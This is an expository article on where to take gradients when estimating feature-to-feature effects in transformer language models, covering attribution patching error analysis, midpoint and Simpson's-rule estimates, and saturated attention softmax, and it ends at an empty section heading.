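# Where to take the gradient when estimating effects between features inside a neural network

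## Features in a language model and how one affects another

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output from these activations. In one common approach, researchers split the activations into features, which are learned directions that often match something a person can name, such as plural nouns. They then estimate how much each feature changes a later feature or the model's output.

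To measure one feature's effect on another exactly, researchers change the first feature, rerun the model and see how much the second changes. Large models have too many components to do this for each one, so they estimate the effects with gradients, which a single backward pass computes for all activations at once. A gradient is the slope at one point, so the estimate depends on which point they choose.

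### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the stream. Leaving out the token position, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the update in layer $\ell$ as

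$$r'_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_k \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,k}, \qquad r_\ell = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Because the updates only add to the stream, a direction that layer 2 writes is still available to layer 5. Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component can influence any later one, even one several layers away.

The MLP treats each token position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies an activation function to each number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which gives zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. GELU and SiLU are smooth variants.

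Attention moves information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. The weight that position $t$ puts on position $s$ is a softmax over products of queries and keys, in the standard form that *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also uses:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

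Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output at $t$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. A mask removes later positions from the sum, so a token's activations never depend on the tokens that follow it.

Most models also normalize the stream before each attention or MLP step, so in the notation above the MLP's input is $\mathrm{Norm}(r'_\ell)$ (*Weight Patching*, 2026). Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Because of the division, a change along one direction of the stream also slightly rescales every other direction.

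The nonlinear steps in the model are the activation function, the softmax, the product of attention weights with values, and the division in the normalization. Without them, every effect would be proportional to the change that caused it, and a single gradient would give all effects exactly.

### Dictionaries of features

Neurons look like the natural units for an explanation, but many of them are polysemantic: they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this to the limited room that a model has for representing concepts. Researchers therefore learn a new set of units for each place in the model, a dictionary, usually by training a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with one wide hidden layer that receives an activation vector $x$ and has to reproduce it from a few terms. Marks, Rager and colleagues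 (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector giving a feature's direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's value, which measures how strongly the feature is present on this token. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary does not reproduce.

To compute $f_i(x)$, the encoder gives each feature a score and then applies a rule that sets most scores to zero. Published dictionaries use different rules. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU, the Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU (which zeroes any score below a threshold), and the Llama Scope dictionaries use TopK (which keeps only the $k$ largest scores). Li (2026) reports in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that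 the public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model from 2023, keep 16 of their 32,768 features at each position.

Marks and colleagues asked human raters to score how easy randomly chosen features and neurons from Pythia-70M were to understand, on a scale of 0 to 100. Features averaged 52.8 and neurons averaged 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a general sample of people might have given different scores.

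Marks and colleagues found that the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in their dictionaries. When they removed the error terms of the residual stream, the model's performance on choosing verb forms broke down, so they kept $\varepsilon(x)$ as a separate component. In the running model, they replaced $x$ with the right-hand side of the equation. This leaves the computed values unchanged but turns each $f_i$ into a variable that one can alter or differentiate.

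There is a trap in this step. If the software computes the error as $x$ minus the reconstruction, then raising $f_i$ lowers the error by exactly the same amount, and the gradient with respect to $f_i$ comes out as zero. The remedy is to hold $\varepsilon$ constant. The gradient of any later quantity $m$ is then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i ,$$

the gradient with respect to the whole activation, projected onto the feature's direction.

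A transcoder is another kind of sparse dictionary, trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as an MLP with a sparse hidden layer, much wider than the original. With one sparse autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, the MLP's neurons and their activation functions still lie between the two sets of features. A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own features, whose values combine linearly into the output. Its error term is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output.

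### Activation patching

The exact test for an effect is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric is a single number computed from the model's output:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x).$$

It should be low for the singular prompt and high for the plural one. To test a component $a$, which may be a neuron, a feature or a whole vector, one runs the model on "The teachers" and stores the value of $a$. One then runs "The teacher" twice, once untouched and once with the stored value in place of the component's own, and lets everything downstream recompute. The change in the metric is the indirect effect:

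$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{teacher}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{teachers}})\big) - m(x_{\text{teacher}}).$$

The do-notation comes from the theory of causality and means that we set the value by hand. The original value is the one $a$ has in the run we are altering, here "The teacher", and the replacement value is the one we put in its place. When $a$ is a feature, patching adds a multiple of its direction, $(f_i^{\text{replacement}} - f_i^{\text{original}})\, v_i$, to the activation and leaves the other features and the error term unchanged.

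Many papers instead use the terms "clean" and "corrupted" prompts, which don't specify the direction of the swap. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put values from the reference prompt into the clean run. Nanda does the reverse in *Attribution Patching* and argues that the two directions provide different evidence. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer, while putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. The direction also matters for gradients because it determines which value is the original.

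### What to put in place of the original value

Replacement values can come from running the model on a second prompt. Any component with the same value in both runs then has an effect of exactly zero. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", this is true of every activation at the token "The", because the prompts are identical up to that point. The comparison therefore isolates what the model does with grammatical number, but it misses components that both prompts need equally.

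Often there is no natural second prompt, so researchers set the component to zero or to its mean over a set of texts. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally regard zero as unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero. Sparse autoencoder features meet that condition, since nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Zeroing a typical neuron, whose default value is not zero, can put the model in a state that no text produces. Using the mean keeps the component at a typical level and removes only what is particular to the prompt. Marks and colleagues used zero to score features when they had only a single input. To see how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserved, they set everything outside it to its mean for each token position.

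The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. Li and Subramani removed sets of components by setting them to zero, measured the drop in the model's accuracy on six tasks, and reached the same conclusions when they used means instead. This may not hold for a single component, because the replacements can lie at very different distances from the original value, and that distance largely determines whether a gradient gives a usable estimate.

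### Effects on a later feature

The metric $m$ can be the value of a later feature instead of a quantity from the model's output, and the formula then gives the effect of one feature on another. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M for a feature that responds to the next item in a sequence. In an earlier circuit, built from effects on the output, nothing fed into this feature. Using the feature as the metric, Mueller found detectors for single numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences.

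A feature may strongly change a second feature that matters for the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Mueller illustrates this with an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Chaining effects between features is therefore an unreliable way to infer an effect on the output, and testing a method on output effects gives only weak evidence of its accuracy between features.

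One also has to decide which paths to count. Let $u$ be the value of an early feature, $d$ the value of a later one, and $r$ the state of everything between them, so that $d = g(u, r(u))$. If $u$ changes to $u'$, then

$$\text{total effect} = g(u', r(u')) - g(u, r(u)), \qquad \text{direct effect} = g(u', r(u)) - g(u, r(u)).$$

The total effect of one feature on a later one includes the responses of the components between them. The direct effect counts only the path straight through the residual stream, with those components held at their original values. Suppose a plural-noun feature directly raises a later feature by 2 and also switches on an intermediate component that lowers it by 1.8. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.2. Both numbers are correct, but because the two paths nearly cancel, a small relative error in estimating either one can produce an error larger than the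 total effect.

The term "indirect effect" can be confusing here because it treats the prompt as the cause and the component as a mediator between the prompt and the output. If the component is treated as the cause, the same quantity is a total effect, since it includes every path from the component to the output.

The total derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$ contains the direct derivative plus, for each intermediate component $c$, the derivative of $d$ with respect to $c$ times that of $c$ with respect to $u$. Marks and colleagues subtract these products to isolate the direct derivative when they score an edge (a connection from one specified feature to another) between the residual streams of neighbouring layers. They then multiply by the gradient of the output metric with respect to $d$, so their edge score measures an effect on the output through $d$, not the change in $d$.

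### The Jacobian entry between two features

The derivative of a later feature with respect to an earlier one is an entry of a Jacobian, the matrix of all such derivatives. For dictionaries one layer apart, Li writes the entry for earlier feature $i$ and later feature $j$ as

$$W_{ji} = e_j^{\mathsf T} J\, d_i .$$

The product $W_{ji} = e_j J d_i$ can be read from right to left. Raising feature $i$ by a small amount $h$ moves the residual stream by $h\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The layer, whose derivative is the matrix $J$, turns this into a movement of $h J d_i$ in the next stream. The later encoder's row $e_j$ then converts that movement into a change of $h\,e_j J d_i$ in feature $j$'s score. Multiplying $W_{ji}$ by the full change in feature $i$ gives the estimated effect on that score.

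Definitions of one feature's effect on another vary in what they hold fixed. Li holds all other token positions fixed and lets both the layer's attention and its MLP respond. Farnik and colleagues place a dictionary on each side of a single MLP and differentiate the later feature's value after the encoder's selection rule, so the derivative is zero for any feature that is off. This makes the matrix of derivatives manageable. With about 32,000 features on each side, it has around a billion entries per token, but if each dictionary keeps 32 features, at most 32 × 32 entries can be nonzero.

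Whatever the definition, the entry is a slope at one setting of the activations, called the linearization point. If the input to a single ReLU neuron rises from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2. A gradient taken at −1, where the slope is zero, predicts no change, while a gradient taken at 2, where the slope is one, predicts a change of 3. Both slopes are correct, but neither estimate gives the true change of 2.

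For smooth functions a Taylor expansion shows how the error grows. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply it to the effect on an output metric $m$ of moving an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$:

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $a$. A gradient estimate keeps only the leading term. Doubling the change doubles that term but quadruples the curvature term it leaves out, so an estimate that works for a slight nudge can fail when a feature goes from its full value to zero. The ReLU neuron is a harder case, because its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink and the expansion contains no curvature term that could repair the estimate.

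Researchers accept these errors because models have too many components to patch one at a time. Kramár and colleagues counted $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron nodes, one for each neuron at each token position, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every node. At a hundred passes a second, patching every node once would take about ten months, and a reliable result requires averaging over many prompt pairs. Attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient at the original value by the change in the activation, estimates the effects of all the nodes for a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass.

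## The gradient at a single point

Attribution patching treats the metric as a function of one activation. Take the run that the patch will alter, keep its prompt fixed, and let $F(z)$ be the metric when component $a$ has the value $z$ and everything downstream recomputes. If $a_0$ is the original value and $a_1$ the replacement value, activation patching measures $F(a_1) - F(a_0)$. A first-order Taylor expansion of $F$ around $a_0$ gives the estimate

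$$F(a_1) - F(a_0) \approx \nabla F(a_0) \cdot (a_1 - a_0).$$

Computing the right-hand side requires no patched run. Component $a$ has the value $a_0$ in the unaltered run, so an ordinary backward pass through that run gives $\nabla F(a_0)$. The same pass gives the gradient for every other component, because each gradient is taken at that component's value in the unaltered run. The replacement values come from a forward pass on the second prompt.

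Nanda, Kramár and colleagues, and Marks and colleagues all take the gradient on the run they patch into, so they take it at the original value. Nanda patches into the corrupted run, while the others patch into the clean run.

For one scalar metric, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes about as much as four, or 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch each head at all positions together, then patch by position only the heads that matter.

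The computational saving shrinks when there are many metrics, because a backward pass computes the derivatives of only one number. When the metrics are the values of later features, each later feature needs its own backward pass. Estimating the effects of all earlier features on 500 later ones takes the same two forward passes but 500 backward passes.

The estimate for a whole activation also equals the sum of the estimates for its features and its error term, which is generally not true of exact effects. Nanda points out that the sum has to stay within one layer. A head in layer 7 acts partly through heads in layer 8, so adding estimates across layers would count some effects twice.

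The choice of component can also determine whether a nonlinear step makes the estimate inaccurate. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after, but the gradient estimates differ. When a patch switches on a ReLU neuron that was off, the estimate from the gradient with respect to the neuron's input is zero, while the estimate from the gradient with respect to its output is the true change in the output times the slope of whatever comes afterwards. Kramár and colleagues therefore take each neuron's value after the activation function. A feature's value $f_i$ already includes the encoder's selection rule, so that rule causes no error for the altered feature, though it can still cause errors for the later feature being measured.

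### The error at the two ends and at the midpoint

We can take a Taylor expansion around any point, and the original value may not be the best choice. To compare the possible points, let $g(t) = F(a_0 + t(a_1 - a_0))$, where $t = 0$ gives the original value and $t = 1$ gives the replacement value. The exact effect is $g(1) - g(0)$. Multiplying the gradient at any point on this line by the full change $a_1 - a_0$ gives the slope $g'(t)$ at that point.

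Let $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ be the first three derivatives of $g$ at the midpoint, $t = \tfrac12$. Expanding everything around the midpoint gives

$$\begin{aligned} g(1) - g(0) &= g_1 + \tfrac{1}{24} g_3 + \dots \\ g'(0) &= g_1 - \tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac18 g_3 - \dots \\ g'(1) &= g_1 + \tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac18 g_3 + \dots \end{aligned}$$

The error of each estimate is the estimate minus the exact effect. It is $-\tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac1{12} g_3$ at the original value and $+\tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac1{12} g_3$ at the replacement value, so the second-order errors at the two ends are equal and opposite. If the curve bends downwards, its slope is too steep at the start and too shallow at the end.

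Averaging the two end slopes cancels the second-order error and leaves an error of $+\tfrac1{12} g_3$. The midpoint slope has no second-order error, and its remaining error is $-\tfrac1{24} g_3$, which is half as large and opposite in sign. Halving the change in the activation divides $g_2$ by four and $g_3$ by eight, so both estimates improve faster than an end slope does as the change gets smaller.

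The exact effect is the integral of the slope from 0 to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, identify the average of the slopes at the two ends with the trapezoid rule for approximating this integral, and the midpoint slope with the midpoint rule. Adding the average of the end slopes to twice the midpoint slope and dividing by three gives Simpson's rule, which also cancels the third-order error.

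Some metrics change only to second order around the original value. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe this problem for the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered output distribution has moved from the unaltered one. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the unaltered run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero for every component. Suppose the divergence grows as $kt^2$ along the line from the original value ($t=0$) to the replacement value ($t=1$), so that the exact effect is $k$. The estimate is then 0 using the gradient at the original value, $2k$ at the replacement value, and exactly $k$ at the midpoint. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference, where a logit is the score the model gives a token before the final softmax.

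A milder version of the same problem affects log probabilities. Nanda notes that a token's log probability is almost flat when the model is already confident of it. The logit difference has no flat region because it is linear in the final logits. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that it might therefore suit attribution patching better. They used log probability because the logit difference depends on a second token, and several tokens may be equally plausible.

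### Why the original value is the convenient one

All components have their original values in the same run, which is not true of any other point. Taking the gradient at one component's replacement value requires running the model with that component at $a_1$ and everything else unaltered. That forward pass already gives $F(a_1)$, and therefore the exact effect, so the gradient is unnecessary. The midpoint requires a forward and a backward pass per component, while activation patching requires only a forward pass per component.

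The second prompt's run does not give the replacement-end gradient. Component $a$ has the value $a_1$ in that run, but every other activation also differs. Suppose the metric is a product $a \cdot b$, as when an attention weight multiplies a value. In the original run $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and in the other run $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. Patching $a$ alone moves the metric from 2 to 6, an effect of 4. The metric is linear in $a$, so its gradient is 2 at both ends of the patch, and multiplying this by the change of 2 in $a$ gives the correct effect of 4. The gradient from the other run is 5, which gives an estimate of 10.

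The two gradients agree only where the prompt affects the output entirely through the patched state. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a place a complete cut. The readout, which is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, is a complete cut because only the final normalization and the conversion to logits follow it. For prompts of equal length, all positions of one layer together also form a complete cut. A single position in a middle layer is not one, since the output also depends on the other positions, and a single feature is much further from being one.

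One can try to save the midpoint by moving a whole activation vector halfway and using one gradient there for all of its features. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the error of this method. If $\Delta$ is the full change in the activation, $v$ the part that one patches, $w$ the gradient at the midpoint of $\Delta$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives there, the exact effect of patching $v$ is

$$w \cdot v + \tfrac12\, v^{\mathsf T} H (v - \Delta) + \text{third-order terms}.$$

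The joint midpoint's second-order error vanishes when one patches the whole vector ($v = \Delta$), but not when one patches a single feature among many. The gradient at the original value leaves out $\tfrac12 v^{\mathsf T} H v$, which is small when $v$ is small. The term the joint midpoint leaves out also contains the full change $\Delta$, so the midpoint can give the worse estimate for a small feature in a large change.

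The choice of point matters when the metric is a product $u \cdot w$ of two features that both go from 0 to 1. Patching either feature alone changes nothing, and patching both changes the metric by 1. At the original values both gradients are 0, which is correct for each single patch. At the joint midpoint both gradients are ½, which is wrong for each single patch, but they sum to the correct effect of patching both. Nanda stresses that activation patching one component at a time also misses such combinations, so the zero is not an error of the gradient.

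### A saturated attention weight

The error formulas assume that the change is small enough for a few terms of the expansion to describe the curve. Attention often breaks this assumption. Both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues note that when only one score varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid. If $s$ is that score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, the attention weight is

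$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Patching a key at one position changes only one score for each query, so this formula applies, but patching a query changes all of its scores and needs the full softmax.

Suppose the patch moves $s$ from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change in score, −12, gives a prediction of −0.030. The slope at the replacement value, −6, is the same, so taking the gradient there, or averaging the gradients at the two ends, gives the same prediction. At the midpoint, $s = 0$, the slope is 0.25 and the prediction is −3.0, although an attention weight cannot fall by more than 1.

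A smaller move, from 1 to −1, puts all the estimates close to the truth.

| Linearization point | Leading error | Score from 1 to −1 (exact: −0.462) | Score from 6 to −6 (exact: −0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | $-\tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac1{12} g_3$ | −0.393 | −0.030 |
| Replacement value | $+\tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac1{12} g_3$ | −0.393 | −0.030 |
| Average of the two ends | $+\tfrac1{12} g_3$ | −0.393 | −0.030 |
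| Midpoint | $-\tfrac1{24} g_3$ | −0.500 | −3.000 |
| Simpson's rule | fifth order | −0.464 | −2.010 |

The two ends give the same result in both columns because the example is symmetric and the sigmoid has no curvature at zero. For the small move, the error is −0.038 at the midpoint and +0.069 at the ends, a ratio of −0.55, close to the −½ that the expansion predicts. For the large move, the errors still have opposite signs but no longer follow the formulas. Adding more terms at the midpoint would not help, because the Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for scores between −π and π, and 6 is well outside that range.

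The direction of the swap matters when the attention weight is saturated at only one end of the move. If $s$ goes from 6 to 0, the weight falls by 0.498, but the gradient at the original value predicts a fall of 0.015. If $s$ goes from 0 to 6, the weight rises by the same amount, but the gradient predicts a rise of 1.5. Nanda considers the overestimate much less harmful, because a researcher who patches the highest-scoring components will discover it but will probably not examine a component that scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues remove the underestimate for keys and queries by recomputing the softmax exactly. The error is small for moderate changes: if a patch raises an attention weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the gradient at the original value predicts a rise of 0.36, against a true rise of 0.40.

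### Small and large activations

Researchers have compared attribution patching with exact patches mainly by measuring effects on the model's output, as all the tests below do. These tests cover attention heads, neurons, edges between components and whole residual-stream vectors, but no dictionary features, so they provide only indirect evidence about effects between features.

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the correct word is "John", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers except the first MLP layer. They were poor for the first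 MLP layer and for the full residual stream. Nanda presents scatter plots for a single task and no overall error figure, so the experiment shows which kinds of activation work better but not how large the errors are elsewhere.

Nanda's explanation is that linear approximations work well for changes that are small relative to the rest of the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream at one position is the largest possible change at that position. The first MLP layer is a special case because in GPT-2 Small it seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly along the path from one token's vector to another's. Changing one feature moves the stream along a single direction, which would usually be a small change relative to the rest of the stream.

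The estimates can also be too large in GPT-2 Small, because some heads act as backups. When a researcher removes one of the heads that copy the correct name, later heads adjust their attention and copy the name instead. These adjustments can cancel the effect of the full patch even if the slope at the original value is not zero, so attribution patching can give a head a high score when patching it does almost nothing. Nanda considers this mistake useful because it draws attention to a head that matters whenever its backups fail.

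For other settings, Nanda guesses that attribution patching will do worse in circuits that rely heavily on MLPs or pass through many layers of nonlinear steps, and better when the component is close to the metric. Nanda says these guesses have limited empirical backing. The metric can be a neuron in the middle of the model, in which case "close" means close to that neuron. If Nanda is right, estimates of effects on a feature one layer later should be more accurate than estimates of effects on the output, unless the later feature's own threshold makes them less accurate.

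Kramár and colleagues also tested whether attribution patching needs carefully matched prompts. In one experiment on Pythia-12B, they took replacement values from an unrelated sentence, and the method was only somewhat less effective at finding the attention nodes and neurons with the largest effects on the output. However, they used only one such pair of sentences, and finding the largest effects is easier than estimating their size.

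### Testing the role of layer normalization

Nanda put much of the blame for the poor residual-stream results on layer normalization. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, normalization projects the stream onto a sphere of fixed radius. At a vector $v$ its derivative is proportional to

$$I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes any change along $v$ itself and keeps changes at right angles to it. In two dimensions with radius 1, replace $v = (1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. The normalized vector changes by $(-1, 1)$, but the derivative at $v$ predicts $(0, 1)$. It registers the new direction and misses the loss of the old one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions a small patch is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so this error should matter mainly for large patches. Nanda had expected residual-stream estimates near the final layer to be almost perfect, found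 that they were not, and suggested treating the normalization's scale as a constant.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by removing the normalization from GPT-2 Small. They replaced the division by each vector's own standard deviation with a division by a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, while fine-tuning the model for 300 steps. On held-out text, the resulting model had a loss of 3.08, against 3.01 for a control fine-tuned for equally long with its normalization intact. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in the original model, the control and the model without normalization, using 480 prompts of the same name-completion kind and patching the residual stream before each layer.

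Removing normalization did not improve the estimates. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over token positions in the control and subtracted the same sum for the model without normalization, so a positive difference would mean an improvement. The difference averaged −0.026 over layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The researchers conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinear steps.

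They also measured the error of direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by holding the scale of the final normalization constant. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and zero in the model without normalization, which confirms that the removal made the direct path to the output exactly linear. The remaining attribution patching error must therefore have come from paths through later attention and MLP layers. The result covers one small model, one task and whole-stream patches. Normalization could still matter for single features, although by Nanda's geometric argument it should matter even less there.

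### Accuracy on edges

Syed and colleagues examined edges rather than whole components. An edge is the contribution that one attention head or MLP makes to the input of a later one. They patched corrupted values into the clean run and took the gradient at the clean value. To test accuracy, they used a task in which a model completes Python docstrings, because earlier researchers had found the circuit for this task in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. That model was small enough that they could patch every edge exactly.

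Attribution patching's estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects on the output, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope equals the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the exact effects' standard deviation to that of the estimates, so the two varied by almost the same amount. Edges with high estimates did tend to have about half the estimated effect, but scatter alone would produce that pattern even if attribution patching overestimated no more often than it underestimated.

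To find the source of one large error, they gradually moved the most extreme outlier's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The metric rose along a concave curve, steep at first and then flattening. Corrupting the edge improved the model's answer slightly, but the gradient at the clean value predicted a much larger improvement. In the notation above, $g_2$ is negative, so the error at the original value, $-\tfrac12 g_2$, is positive. The other outliers they checked also had concave curves. But they picked these edges because their scores were too high, so the check doesn't cover edges whose effects the gradient missed.

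The docstring model has no MLPs, so its errors must come from attention, normalization or both, rather than from activation functions. Attention is the likelier source because removing normalization did not help in GPT-2 Small, though the two experiments used different models and different kinds of patch.

### A test of midpoint gradients

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the errors of midpoint gradients on 90 tasks in fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They patched the whole state at the readout, where the exact effect is the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts. Their metric was the logit difference between the two correct answers. Many of their test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions. At a complete cut, averaging attribution patching over both directions gives the average of the two end slopes, so on these sets they could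 compare that average with the midpoint slope.

The errors followed the expansion closely. Leaving out one model, the midpoint estimate and the two-ended average had errors of opposite sign in 880 of the 882 combinations of model and task where neither error was exactly zero. The median ratio of the midpoint error to the two-ended error was −0.52, and half of the ratios lay between −0.53 and −0.51. Simpson's rule was closer to the exact effect than either estimate in all but three tasks. The midpoint estimates were accurate, with a median error between 0.05% and 3.8% depending on the model.

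Tanyel and Ayvaz left out Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final logits with the saturating function $30 \tanh(o/30)$. They excluded it after seeing its results, but the exclusion did not create the pattern, since the signs were also opposite in 51 of Gemma's 52 such tasks. Removing the cap reduced the median error of the midpoint estimates from 6.1% to 3.3%.

These small errors contrast with Nanda's poor results for the residual stream near the final layer. One reason may be that Nanda used a single gradient at the original value, which leaves a second-order error. Taking the gradient at the midpoint, or averaging the gradients at the two ends, cancels that error. The tasks also differ, and Nanda gives no figures for a direct comparison.

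The readout is also the easiest place to test a linearization, because no attention or MLP follows it and the logit difference avoids the final softmax. The ratio of −½ between the errors holds only at a complete cut, because elsewhere reversing the pair changes the surrounding sentence and therefore the function $F$.

Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the first-order theory was less reliable. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping only the part of the state along it changes the answer. Their maps of six small models covered about 18,000 places that the change in the prompt could reach. At each place, they used midpoint gradients to compute the largest effect that any single direction should have to first order. At least one trained direction exceeded this maximum at 4,894 places. When they held attention weights at their original values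 there, 85% of the trained direction's effect disappeared. Because training rewards large effects, it favors directions whose effects a linear estimate understates. Dictionary features aren't selected this way and may exceed their estimates less often, but a feature that changes where a later head attends acts through the same nonlinear computation of attention weights.

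## Effects hidden by a saturated attention softmax

A feature can affect an attention head by changing what the head copies, through the value vectors, or where it attends, through the queries and keys. Gradients handle changes to the values well because the head's output is linear in the values when the attention weights are fixed. Changes to the queries and keys pass through the softmax. When the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax's slope is close to zero, as in the single-score sigmoid example, even if patching a query or key would shift the head's attention to a different token.

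### Why the gradient vanishes

Take one head at one query position. Let $s_k$ be the score for source position $k$, let $A_k$ be the attention weight, and let $g_k = \partial m/\partial A_k$ be the change in the metric $m$ per unit of extra weight on position $k$. Raising the score of position $j$ raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1 - A_j), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = -A_j A_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

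Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, combine these with the chain rule to get

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Suppose position 1 has nearly all the weight. Every $A_k$ in the sum is then tiny for $j = 1$, and the factor $A_j$ in front is tiny for any other $j$. All the score gradients are therefore close to zero, however much the values of $g$ differ. The gradients for the query and the keys are built from these score gradients, so they are close to zero too.

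Suppose an attention head gives three tokens scores of 6, 0 and 0, so their weights are 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Suppose also that the metric is linear in these weights, rising by 1 per unit of weight on the first token, 3 on the second and 0 on the third. Patching the query changes the scores to 0, 6 and 0, which moves nearly all the weight to the second token and raises the metric by 1.99. Attribution patching multiplies the metric's gradient with respect to each score by the change in that score, and the sum of these products predicts a rise of 0.044, about 45 times too small.

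The gradient gives a poor estimate only when the scores change a lot. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025. If a patch raises the second token's score by 0.5, its weight goes from 0.0025 to 0.0041, and an estimate near zero is about right. A single feature therefore has a large hidden effect on a head only if it can move that head's scores by several units.

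The gradient of a score can also vanish when no key dominates. Edin and colleagues give an example in which a head puts weight 0.5 on each of two tokens with the same value vector. Removing either score doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token, but removing both does. They call this attention self-repair. Since $g_j - g_k$ is zero, the score gradient is zero, and attribution patching correctly predicts that patching either score alone has no effect. But it misses the joint effect, as does exact patching of single components.

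### False negatives among queries and keys

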